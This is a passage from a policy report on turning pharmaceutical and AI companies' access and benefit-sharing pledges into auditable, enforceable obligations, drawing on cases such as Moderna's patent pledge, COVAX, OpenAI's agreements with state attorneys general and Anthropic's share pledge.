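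Phone surveys work well for checking clinics but are less accurate for checking homes. Patients forgot what they had paid, bought several medicines at once, or had poorly labelled packets. The method also requires phone numbers, which the researchers had collected in person, and it misses people who have no phone.

### A public register and a checklist

Boston University set up the Access Observatory in 2017 as a public register of companies' access programmes. It serves Access Accelerated, a partnership of more than 20 drug companies that works with the World Bank on long-term illnesses. By 2021 the register held 101 programme reports from 19 companies (Heerdegen, Cellini and colleagues, 2022, *Digital Health Technologies Applied by the Pharmaceutical Industry to Improve Access*).

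Companies' own teams write the entries in the Access Observatory, Boston University's register of their programmes. *The Access Observatory Report 2019* (2020) explains that the university reviews entries for completeness, clarity and consistency, but this review does not establish whether they are true. At the end of 2019, nearly half of the 75 active programmes listed had submitted data on results, up from a third of 62 programmes in the first report. Boston University's *Pharma Companies Are Investing in Social Good. Could They Do Better?* notes that only one programme in three reported a formal assessment of local needs.

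Umeh, Rockers and colleagues (2020), in *Public reporting on pharmaceutical industry-led access programs*, tested what the public could find out about drug companies' access programmes. They randomly picked one programme from each of the 20 largest research-based companies and searched for answers to a checklist WHO had written for governments considering such programmes.

| Information the public could find | Programmes, out of 20 |
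|---|---|
| The health need and the objectives | 20 |
| Targets, outputs or results | 19 |
| Money budgeted or spent | 7 |
| How the programme would monitor and evaluate itself | 4 |
| Whether another approach would suit the need better | 1 |
| Risks | 1 |
| What the government would have to contribute | 0 |
| Plans for when the programme ends | 0 |

The scoring was generous, since a programme got credit for answering half of a two-part question. But the study measured only what companies published, and some may have had unpublished evaluation plans. One programme per company is also too few to rank the companies.

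The least common answers on the list were among the most useful. If Novartis had first asked patients in the eight counties which medicines they took and where they bought them, it would have learned about nifedipine and the private chemists before choosing the basket.

### The case against a trial for every programme

Companies can fairly object that full trials cost too much to run for every programme. Ashigbie and colleagues note that organisations often cite cost and complexity when they skip evaluations. The first round of interviews in Kenya alone would have cost more than many small programmes spend on patients. A programme in a single hospital has nothing to randomise. A trial can also measure results too early, as the Kenyan one arguably did, when most of the medicines in the basket were still not in stock.

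Honest evaluation also carries a commercial risk. Novartis paid for a rigorous test and a leading medical journal published the disappointing result, while competitors that tested nothing had no bad result to explain. Rockers and colleagues had earlier found 120 company access programmes, of which only seven had a published evaluation and none had a high-quality one. *Seeking truer measures of success* (Ramirez, Gajeelee and colleagues, 2021) gives a lack of incentives to collect and report good data as one of the reasons.

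These arguments support running fewer trials, but not relying on the companies' own totals. The Boston researchers recommended cheaper evaluations built around phone surveys and interviews. A company could run a trial before it takes a large programme to many countries and use phone surveys for its other programmes. A verifier could then visit a few randomly chosen sites, so that the company couldn't show only its best ones.

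### What AI user counts leave out

AI developers usually report how many users they have, and may count anyone who sent one message during the period. Suppose a developer offers a free plan in poorer countries and reports 1,000,000 users. If 700,000 of them would have used the product anyway, the offer brought in 300,000. If 40% of those are still active after three months, the offer has added 120,000 continuing users, or 12% of the reported total.

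The developer can tell from its logs who is still active, but not how many of them would have used the product without the offer. It could estimate this with a staggered launch, offering the plan in about half of Kenya's 47 counties, chosen at random, six months before the others. If 10% of adults used the product in the first group and 7% in the second, about seven in ten users in the first group would have used it without the offer. A staggered launch should be easier than it was for Novartis, because an AI plan needs no import licence or shelf space, though some people in the later counties would borrow an account from a friend in an earlier one.

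Figures by country have the same weakness. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 28% in the United States used a generative AI product at least once in the second half of 2025. A farmer who tried a chatbot once counts as much in these figures as a programmer who uses one all day.

Who uses AI, and for what, can matter more than total use. In September 2025 Anthropic published an index that compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age people. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Singapore scored about 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. More than half of India's use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. Growth in India's total use could therefore come largely from software engineers, in which case it would be weak evidence that AI was helping rural clinics.

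### Field studies of AI in poorer countries

Evidence on outcomes has to come from studies of particular services. One of the largest tested a tool at Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked clinicians' notes during visits and flagged possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with the tool switched on for a randomly chosen group of clinicians.

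Independent doctors then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When the clinics followed up with patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

A drop in errors is a much better measure than a count of clinicians with accounts, but it doesn't show that patients' health improved. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so a study needs very many patients, or sicker ones, to detect a difference in health. The reviewers also worked from written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. OpenAI helped run the study, so a replication without its involvement would be valuable.

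An average can also hide harm to some users. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either an AI adviser over WhatsApp or a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had made no difference to average performance. It had improved performance by about 15% for owners who were doing well at the start, but reduced it by about 8% for those who were doing badly. A developer that reported only the number of owners it advised would have counted both groups as beneficiaries.

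Results from schools are more encouraging. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot. Pupils who won a place by lottery scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who didn't, a large gain for a short course. But the other pupils got no extra lessons, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the extra teaching time. A third group that had extra lessons with a teacher but no chatbot would have made that possible.

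All three studies tested models that are now out of date. Newer models may do better, though the Kenyan business owners may have struggled as much with choosing and applying advice as with its quality. Developers could keep the evidence current by repeating a short study, with the same tests, on each major model.

### Measuring the language goal

A coalition wants 3.4 billion more people to be able to use AI in their own language and voice. It has promised benchmarks but has not yet said what they will measure. The Gates Foundation points out that voice matters most where typing is impractical, and that dialect and idiom can change a sentence's meaning. A written test of a model would miss both problems, so the coalition needs to test the tools with people using them.

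The developer should start by publishing the list of languages, the number of speakers of each, and how many of those speakers can already use AI in that language. Otherwise it could later take credit for people who already had access. Someone who speaks two of the languages should be counted only once.

A verifier could then recruit a random sample of adults for each language and give them a few spoken tasks, such as finding out when a feverish child needs a clinic, on the phone they normally use. A person would pass only if the answer was correct and they understood it. Suppose a language has 10 million adult speakers, 60% of them can get online, and half of those pass. The coalition could then count 3 million people, whereas it might have counted all 10 million if it had only benchmarked the model.

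Interviewing 400 people per language would measure the pass rate to within about five percentage points. Testing 50 languages would take 20,000 phone interviews, or about $337,000 at the rate the Boston researchers paid for household calls in Kenya. Calls would leave out people without phones, so the verifier should also visit 2,000 more people, which would add about $372,000 at the price of the first-round interviews. Costs would differ elsewhere, but roughly $700,000 a round is small for a coalition that includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

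## Making a promise legally binding

A survey can show that a company has missed its target, but the company may lose nothing unless someone has the right to sue it and a remedy worth suing for. A court might order the company to keep its promise or to pay for the harm it caused. A contract can also let the other side take back something the company wants to keep, such as a licence.

### Moderna's patent pledge

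On 8 October 2020, before regulators in Europe or the United States had authorised any Covid vaccine, the American company Moderna publicly pledged not to enforce its patents against companies making Covid vaccines "while the pandemic continues". It also offered to license them for use after the pandemic. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech were already developing a vaccine that, like Moderna's, used mRNA.

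On 7 March 2022, Moderna published what it called an update to its pledge. It promised never to enforce its COVID-19 patents against manufacturers whose vaccines were solely for use in 92 low- and middle-income countries. Elsewhere, it now expected manufacturers to take a licence on commercial terms. That September, it sued Pfizer and BioNTech in England for infringing two patents. They replied that the earlier pledge had given them permission to use the patents.

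In July 2024 the High Court of England and Wales ruled on the pledge's meaning in *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024). Moderna argued that the pledge did not cover Pfizer and BioNTech, because they had started work before it was made and believed they were using their own technology. The judge disagreed, since Moderna had addressed the pledge to anyone making vaccines against the pandemic. But he held that it gave only consent, which Moderna could withdraw. Pfizer and BioNTech therefore had permission for 17 months, until the update.

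Pfizer and BioNTech would have done better with a contract. Under the law of Massachusetts, where Moderna has its headquarters, a contract requires an offer, an acceptance and something given in return. The judge found none of these. Pfizer and BioNTech admitted that they had not relied on the pledge when they made their vaccine, and they had never told Moderna that they were acting on it. They also argued that Moderna had waived its rights under US federal law. The judge rejected this too, and added that Moderna could have retracted any waiver before the two companies had materially changed their position in reliance on it.

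Moderna's pledge ended with a standard paragraph for investors describing its forward-looking statements as "neither promises nor guarantees". American companies add such warnings because a 1995 law then protects them from some investor lawsuits over predictions that turn out wrong. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the paragraph mattered only to investors, but the judge held that any reasonable reader would take it to mean that Moderna could change its mind. The law professor Contreras (2024) blames the paragraph in the title of *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*. An AI developer that attaches similar wording to a promise of free access likewise leaves itself free to change its mind.

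The pledge had no clear end date either. Moderna claimed that the pandemic period had ended in the UK by July 2021, when the country had more vaccine than it needed. Pfizer and BioNTech put the end at 5 May 2023, when WHO's emergency committee advised that the international emergency was over. The judge found that the wording did not settle the question, but he would have chosen the later date if he had to. The two dates are 22 months apart, which is a long time for a manufacturer to be unsure whether its sales are lawful.

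Still, the judge thought the pledge had some use, because manufacturers could learn from it that Moderna would probably agree to a contract if asked. Such a contract could have fixed the end date and ruled out early withdrawal. JUVE Patent's *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer* reports that Moderna is seeking damages for its competitors' sales after 8 March 2022.

Moderna's promise never to enforce its patents in the 92 countries may be less secure than it sounds, because it too is a public statement that no manufacturer has to sign. A company in Senegal that relied on the promise to build a factory would have a stronger case than Pfizer did, but getting a signed agreement from Moderna first would be safer.

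### Conditions on money and patents

A company has more reason to sign a contract if the other side has something it wants. The Gates Foundation attaches "global access" terms to its research funding, which require the recipient to share what it learns and make the resulting products available at an affordable price to the people in developing countries who need them most. The foundation also buys shares in companies on these terms, as in 2015, when it committed $52 million to the German vaccine company CureVac. In such deals, the foundation commonly keeps the right to make the company buy back the shares if the company breaks the terms.

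The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics, can include a different remedy in its contracts, called a "public health licence". If the developer can't or won't supply the vaccine, the licence lets CEPI bring in another manufacturer to make it using the results of the funded project. This can help patients more than damages would, provided the second manufacturer also gets the know-how and the rights to any older patents it needs.

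In both cases the funder can enforce the terms but patients can't, and a funder that wants to work with the company again may be reluctant to sue. The parties can also dispute what "affordable" means unless the contract gives a price or a way to calculate one. And a company that doesn't need the money can refuse the conditions. Pfizer funded its share of the Covid vaccine's development without American government money, although it sold the government doses in advance.

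The US government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), can attach conditions to patents on its own scientists' work. Since 1 October 2025, any company applying to turn one of these inventions into a medicine, vaccine or device has had to submit an access plan. Under the policy (NIH, 2025), an approved plan becomes part of the licence. The company must report its progress and, within three months of the product's approval, give NIH a publishable version of the plan.

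NIH first proposed asking for the plan when a product entered its final stage of trials. Asking at the application stage gives the agency more power, because the company doesn't yet have the licence. A plan written that early will contain more guesses, so the company can revise it with NIH's approval.

If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, NIH can charge it an extra royalty, narrow the uses the licence covers, take away its exclusive rights or end the licence. Having several penalties makes NIH more likely to use one. Ending a licence could leave patients without the product, whereas removing exclusivity lets a second company supply them.

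The requirements are much weaker than the penalties. Every plan must cover access for Americans, but a section on low- and lower-middle-income countries is optional, even though many commenters on the draft wanted it to be compulsory. Companies need to promote access only on "commercially reasonable" terms, and NIH sets no minimum price cut, number of patients or date. It can also waive the requirement in exceptional cases. UAEM, a campaign group started by university students, points out in *NIH Access Planning Goes Into Effect* that the policy covers only inventions from federal laboratories and leaves out the much larger body of university research that NIH funds.

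*Learn About NIH's Draft Intramural Access Planning Policy* (2024), an article in IPWatchdog, warned that even these terms would create "unacceptable commercial risks" and discourage companies from developing government inventions. The worry is reasonable for early-stage inventions, since most will fail and each may attract only one interested company. But UAEM reports that at least five American research universities have adopted a similar policy, first written for the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020, and that their licensing directors saw no pushback from industry. However, UAEM helped write that policy, and companies put off by it may have chosen other inventions without complaining.

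### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

Flu vaccine manufacturers need samples of new flu viruses, and the countries where those viruses appear have sometimes been unable to get the vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. The dispute led WHO's members to adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011.

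Under the framework, a vaccine or antiviral manufacturer that wants samples from WHO's laboratory network signs a standard contract with WHO. It must choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced;
- reserve at least 10% of that vaccine for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments;
- reserve antiviral treatments at affordable prices;
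- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- grant such licences free of royalties.

The words "as it is produced" make the contract much more valuable. A company that makes 5 million doses a week and has promised 10% owes WHO 500,000 in the first week, while its other customers are still waiting for most of theirs. If it had instead promised 10% of its yearly output, it could deliver all of WHO's doses in December.

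If a company fails to deliver, WHO can take the dispute to binding arbitration, although the two sides must agree on how to conduct it. A health ministry waiting for vaccine has no such right. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay WHO an annual contribution, $28 million in total under the original arrangement, which gives poorer countries some benefit between pandemics. No flu pandemic has tested the supply contracts since 2011. A manufacturer may also be able to make a vaccine from a virus's published genetic sequence without asking for a sample.

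Governments are trying to close that gap with the Pandemic Agreement, which covers other diseases and which WHO's members adopted in May 2025. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would have to make 20% of its output available to WHO as it was produced. It would donate at least half of this and sell the rest to WHO at affordable prices.

Countries still have to settle the annex on sharing virus samples and sequences in return for vaccines and other benefits. In *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, Cullinan (2026) reports that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of September's talks wanted standard contracts with manufacturers. The African group wants companies to sign with WHO before they can see the data. Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean countries, rejected "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance"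 as a substitute for contracts.

The European Union opposes such contracts. Its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has called the other side's approach "transactional" and warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). Indonesia, speaking for another group of developing countries, replied that it was normal to want to know what each side had committed to.

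Drug companies object mainly to delay. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's sequence in January 2020, and a long negotiation at that point could have led to many deaths. In 2022 the industry instead offered to reserve part of its future pandemic output for vulnerable people in poorer countries, if governments supported the plan. A standard contract that companies sign years in advance would answer much of the objection about delay. It wouldn't satisfy a company that objects to the size of the contribution, or one that can get the same sequence from an open database.

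The September talks brought countries closer but produced no consensus (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). A note in the draft also leaves open whether to exclude flu viruses, which the older framework already covers. After another round in November, WHO gave May 2027 as the new target (*Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). WHO explains that countries can't sign and ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, so no manufacturer yet owes anything under it.

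### Why COVAX ran short

During the Covid pandemic, Gavi, CEPI and WHO ran COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines and divide them fairly among countries. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and planned at first to give each country enough for up to 20% of its people.

Richer countries had reached the manufacturers first. Pfizer and BioNTech agreed in July 2020 to supply the UK with 30 million doses, months before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and by September they were negotiating to supply the European Union with 200 million. COVAX signed its first agreement with Pfizer in January 2021, for up to 40 million doses. COVAX depended heavily on another manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, but India restricted vaccine exports in spring 2021 when its own cases rose sharply. In May UNICEF, which organised the deliveries, said COVAX was about to ship its 65 millionth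 dose when it should have shipped at least 170 million. COVAX reached 1 billion doses in mid-January 2022, two weeks after the deadline for its target of 2 billion.

The European Union also ran short of vaccine in early 2021, when AstraZeneca delivered too little, but the EU had a signed contract and sued the company in Brussels. AstraZeneca had promised only its "best reasonable efforts". Even so, in June the court ordered it to deliver another 50 million doses by 27 September or pay €10 for each missing dose, up to €500 million in total. AstraZeneca claimed a partial victory because the Commission had asked for far more.

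COVAX also had contracts, but it raised its money later, so it signed many of them after richer buyers had reserved the early doses. Its principle of dividing vaccines by population did not bind manufacturers that had already sold their output elsewhere. A better contract with the Serum Institute would not have overridden India's export restrictions, so COVAX also needed more suppliers in other countries.

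Compensation under a contract may also come too late to help. Gavi paid the American company Novavax about $700 million in advance for vaccines it never received. In a 2024 settlement, Novavax agreed to pay $75 million immediately and $80 million a year until 2028, and offered credit towards future vaccines. Gavi recovered part of its money, but too late to use it for vaccinations in 2021.

### OpenAI's agreements with two states

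OpenAI began as a nonprofit. American law requires nonprofits to use their assets for their charitable purposes, and state attorneys general can sue those that don't. To reorganise, OpenAI therefore had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. It originally planned to remove the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After a review of more than a year, Delaware's attorney general announced in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that she would not object to a revised plan that kept the nonprofit in control. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists the commitments she obtained, including advance notice of major changes to OpenAI's governance.

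The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI that sets several duties an outsider could check. OpenAI's for-profit company must publish a report at least once a year showing progress towards its mission. Its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or a move out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such changes at the nonprofit's expense.

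Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. OpenAI's promises on these points are now auditable obligations, though the memorandum sets no fine for breaking them.

The terms on sharing benefits are much weaker. The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish its Charter, which promises to use advanced AI for the benefit of all, but it doesn't make that promise a separate duty. It sets no amount or deadline and names no group of people outside California who should benefit. OpenAI could satisfy the reporting duty by describing its progress however it likes. A health ministry in Malawi, for example, isn't a party to the agreement and would have to persuade California's attorney general to act.

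One clause could still help people in poorer countries. It requires the for-profit company to give the nonprofit free use of its models, software and staff where the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides. The OpenAI Foundation would therefore have a contractual right to insist on, say, five years of free model use for public clinics. But the memorandum requires only two of the nonprofit's directors to be off the company's board within a year of the reorganisation, so most of the directors making such a request could also sit on the board of the company that would pay for it.

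### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, tried to enforce its original promises in court. He claimed that his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had taken the $38 million he donated for a nonprofit and built a for-profit business worth $800 billion, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued after the three-year time limit and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk's lawyer planned to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal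 would be difficult.

The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* takes the case as evidence that relying on private individuals is a poor way to hold nonprofits to their purposes. Few donors could afford such a lawsuit, and Musk also owned a competing AI company, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives. The time limit for suing is a particular problem for promises without dates. If a company promises to benefit humanity and drifts away from this over ten years, it is hard to say when it broke its promise. With a yearly target, each missed year would set a clear date from which to count the time limit.

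### Public benefit corporations and their investors

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. The intended beneficiaries can't enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A campaign group with a wealthy supporter could afford that, whereas 2% of the company would have cost more than $20 billion.

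Bringing a lawsuit would be easier than winning it. If directors are well informed and have no personal interest in a decision, the law treats them as having done their duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. A board that gave nothing to poorer countries because it wanted to spend more on safety research would almost certainly win. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders, unless its charter requires more.

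A charter could contain firmer terms. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI's company has a clause requiring directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. A developer could adopt a similar clause for benefit-sharing, or commit in its charter to a minimum yearly contribution and an outside audit. Stockholders could enforce a precise clause more easily than a duty to balance, though the company might later amend the clause.

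A company that sells shares to the public also becomes liable for what it tells investors. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration document contained a materially false statement or left out an important fact. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Someone who paid $83 for a share that had fallen to $70 could claim up to $13, unless the company showed the fall had another cause. The 1995 law behind Moderna's investor warning doesn't protect statements in a first public offering, though courts may still give weight to clear warnings in the document.

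This helps more with false statements of fact than with broken promises. If a developer falsely stated that it had already served 10 million people in low-income countries, investors might have a case. If it sincerely promised to serve them and later changed its mind, the original statement wasn't false. Judges also tend to dismiss phrases such as "benefit humanity" as too vague for an investor to rely on. The biggest problem is that investors can recover money only if they have lost some, and dropping an expensive promise could raise the share price.

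### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a contract in which an AI developer would agree in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, defined as a share of the world's economic output. They argued that companies might accept this early because they would probably never have to pay, and could easily afford to if they did.

If world output is $100 trillion a year, a clause might take nothing from the first $100 billion of a company's yearly profit, 1% of profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% of anything above that. A company with $150 billion in profit would owe $500 million, and one with $2 trillion would owe $209 billion. Until a company passed the first threshold, people in poorer countries would get nothing from the clause, however badly they needed help.

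Courts often refuse to enforce a promise to make a gift, so the developer would need to receive something in return or sign a contract with other developers making the same promise. Shareholders might also sue the directors for giving away profits. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts have long allowed corporate donations that could plausibly help the business, for example by earning goodwill. This argument is persuasive for modest gifts, but no court has considered one of $209 billion. A public benefit corporation would have a stronger defence because its directors are allowed to weigh other interests against profit.

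Evasion is probably the bigger problem. A company could move profits to an affiliate that hadn't signed, or keep its reported profit low by spending everything on new data centres. The contract would have to cover the whole corporate group and define profit in detail, and someone would need the right to inspect the accounts.

OpenAI had already tried a related idea. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. The reorganisation of October 2025 removed the caps, so other shareholders would now receive part of any windfall that the nonprofit could once have claimed. In exchange, the nonprofit received ordinary shares and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

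The warrant is firmer than Anthropic's plan to let its board choose whether to add shares to its fund, because it gives the OpenAI Foundation a contractual claim. But OpenAI's profit caps were also part of a legal structure, and the people in charge replaced them when they became inconvenient. The Windfall Trust has been working on institutions that could hold and distribute AI wealth. An outside body of that kind would be a better party to the contract than a foundation whose directors also run the company, because it would have less reason to agree to weaker terms.

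### What funders and states could offer AI developers

WHO can offer virus samples in exchange for binding terms, and NIH can offer patents. A funder or government that wants such terms from an AI developer also needs to offer something the developer can't easily get elsewhere.

| What the developer wants | Who could offer it | What it could owe in return | What it could lose by failing |
|---|---|---|---|
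| Land and electricity for data centres | Governments that have both to spare | A fixed share of computing capacity for public services | Tax relief, or the cost of buying the capacity elsewhere |
| Speech recordings and health data | Language institutes and health ministries, acting together | Service in those languages at a capped price | A fixed sum for each month of delay, and access to new data |
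| Public research money or computing time | Science funders | An access plan for whatever the research produces | The money, or exclusive rights to the results |
| Approval of a change to a nonprofit's control or assets | State attorneys general | Dated spending in poorer countries | The approval, or a court case |

Data is the closest match to virus samples, and its supplier likewise loses leverage after handing it over. Once a developer has trained a model on 10,000 hours of Wolof speech, the university that supplied the recordings can't take back what the model has learned. The university therefore needs a signed contract before it hands over any recordings, and it needs to supply them in stages so that it always has some left to withhold. It would also do better to negotiate jointly with other institutions, because if Senegal asks for free service and a neighbouring country gives away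 similar recordings, the developer will go to the neighbour. A standard contract, like WHO's for flu samples, would make it harder for the developer to avoid such terms.

The COVAX shortfall shows the risk of promising access without reserving capacity. When chips are scarce, a developer will serve customers whose contracts carry penalties before it serves clinics on a free plan. A promise of "free access" would not prevent this, but a contract could reserve 2% of the developer's computing capacity for the clinics, even during shortages. The developer might reasonably ask to release whatever the clinics didn't use.

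Suing a Californian company is expensive for a ministry in Lilongwe, so the contract should reduce the need to sue. The two sides could agree on compensation in advance. If a developer promised accounts for 200,000 health workers, supplied 150,000 and owed $5 a month for each missing account, it would pay $250,000 a month. Courts in many countries will refuse to enforce a sum unrelated to the harm, so the $5 should be roughly what a replacement account would cost. The developer could deposit a year's compensation with a bank, which would pay the ministry when the verifier confirmed the shortfall. If a donor signs on the ministry's behalf, the contract should also let the ministry enforce the terms directly.

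However, poorer countries may have too little to offer the largest developers, and the governments with the most to offer tend to bargain for their own people. California, for example, had something OpenAI badly wanted, and OpenAI's first promise in their agreement was to keep its headquarters in the state.

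## Rewriting two AI pledges as auditable obligations

Anthropic's share pledge and a simple promise of access can both be rewritten so that an outsider could check whether they are kept and act if they are not. The draft clauses are illustrations that no developer has agreed to. Their numbers are debatable, and a lawyer would have to adapt them to local law.

### A share pledge

In October 2026 Anthropic promised its public benefit fund 5% of the company's shares. At the $965 billion valuation announced in May (Anthropic, 2026), those shares were worth about $48 billion. A month later, the shares in the fund were worth $70.3 billion at the offer price of $83. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, which made them worth $75.3 billion. A duty to pay out 5% a year would mean $2.4 billion, $3.5 billion or $3.8 billion, depending on the valuation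 date.

The promise of further shares was ambiguous too. Anthropic offered another 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". That could mean that each threshold is 50% higher than the last, or that each threshold adds half of the baseline.

| Company's value, as a multiple of the baseline | Fund's total if steps compound | Fund's total if steps are measured from the baseline |
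|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% |
| 2.25 | 9% | 9% |
| 2.5 | 9% | 11% |
| 3 | 9% | 13% |

If the company tripled in value, the fund would get two additions on the first reading and four on the second. With a baseline of $965 billion, the four-point difference would be worth about $116 billion.

The prospectus uses compounding steps. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the prospectus's rule, under which Anthropic would issue new shares for each addition. The new shares would dilute the fund's existing stake, so two full additions would bring it to about 8.7% rather than 9%.

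The board can still decline to add anything. Anthropic compared the extra shares to the escalating awards that technology companies give their executives, but an executive who meets the contract's target can usually sue for the shares, while nobody has the right to sue on behalf of the fund's beneficiaries. Outsiders can't replace the board either. As Zinner explains, the trustees who elect most of its members choose their own successors. The founders have enough votes to decide the other seats.

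The illustrative draft keeps Anthropic's baseline and compounding steps but makes the additions compulsory. It also brings in a custodian, a charity independent of the company.

| Term | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|
| Who owes it | Anthropic, and any company that takes it over |
| Baseline | $83 a share, adjusted for stock splits |
| Later steps | Within 60 days of each milestone, the company will add shares equal to 2% of its fully diluted total |
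| Valuation date | 31 December each year, using the average closing price over the previous 60 trading days |
| Payout | At least 5% of the fund's value, in cash, within the next 12 months |
| Recipients | People and organisations outside the company, with at least half the money going to low- and middle-income countries and at least a fifth to low-income ones |
| Exclusions | No recipient may share a director or manager with the company or the fund, or have to spend the money on the company's products |
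| Reporting | A public list of every payment above $100,000, with its recipient, country and purpose, by 31 March |
| Checker | An accounting firm that the custodian appoints |
| Remedy | The custodian holds a tenth of the fund's shares and will sell enough to cover any shortfall plus 10%, then give the proceeds to the Global Fund and Gavi |

If the average share price is $100, the fund's 846.8 million shares are worth $84.7 billion, and it must pay out $4.23 billion. At least $2.12 billion goes to low- and middle-income countries, including $847 million to low-income ones. The rest can go to the displaced workers Anthropic has in mind. If the fund pays only $3 billion, the custodian sells shares worth $1.36 billion to cover the shortfall and the surcharge. The custodian already holds the shares, so it doesn't have to win a lawsuit first. At the offer price, its reserve would cover about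 two years of payouts.

At a constant share price, the fund would give away about 40% of its shares in ten years. This wouldn't reduce the founders' control. The fund's shares generally gain votes when an outsider buys them, but according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders keep 50.1% of the general vote regardless. A milder reason for delay is that selling the shares spreads reported profit over more shares, because they don't count as outstanding in Anthropic's accounts while its subsidiary holds them.

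The exclusions would stop the fund from giving money to the Clinton Health Access Initiative, even though it is one of the organisations that know most about access to medicines, because its head, Neil Buddy Shah, is also due to help manage the fund. To avoid this, Shah could leave one of the posts, or the custodian could approve such grants itself.

### An access pledge

Anthropic has offered free use of Claude to 10,000 scientists around the world for up to a year. That gives a number and a time limit, but Anthropic could fill all 10,000 places in rich countries. Suppose instead that a developer promises to "supply our current models to health workers in Ethiopia, Malawi and Senegal". This names the countries but leaves the developer to decide which model, how much of it and for how long. An illustrative contract with the three health ministries could read:

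1. The developer will open 60,000 accounts, 20,000 in each country, by 30 June 2027 and keep them open until 30 June 2032.
2. Any nurse, midwife, clinical officer or community health worker whom the ministry lists may have one, whoever employs them. Nobody needs a bank card.
3. Each account will run the best model included in the developer's most popular paid plan in the United States, with the same speed and usage limits, within 30 days of its launch there. The developer will reserve enough computing capacity to do this during shortages.
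4. From the second year, the model's scores in Amharic, Chichewa and Wolof will be at least 90% of its English score on a health test that the verifier keeps secret.
5. A user will pay no more than half the American price or 2% of the country's monthly output per person, whichever is lower.
6. The developer may hold back a new model for up to three months at a time if an outside panel certifies that supplying it under this contract would add a serious risk. Meanwhile it will supply the previous one.
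7. The verifier will test 200 randomly chosen accounts in each country every quarter.
8. After two failed quarters in a row in a country, the developer will pay its ministry $5 a month for each account estimated to be failing. Each further failed quarter will extend the contract there by three months.

The contract follows the most popular American plan because a fixed allowance, such as 300 answers a month, would mean little if one request could keep an AI agent running all day. The developer could still reserve its newest model for a more expensive plan, but then most of its American subscribers would not get it either.

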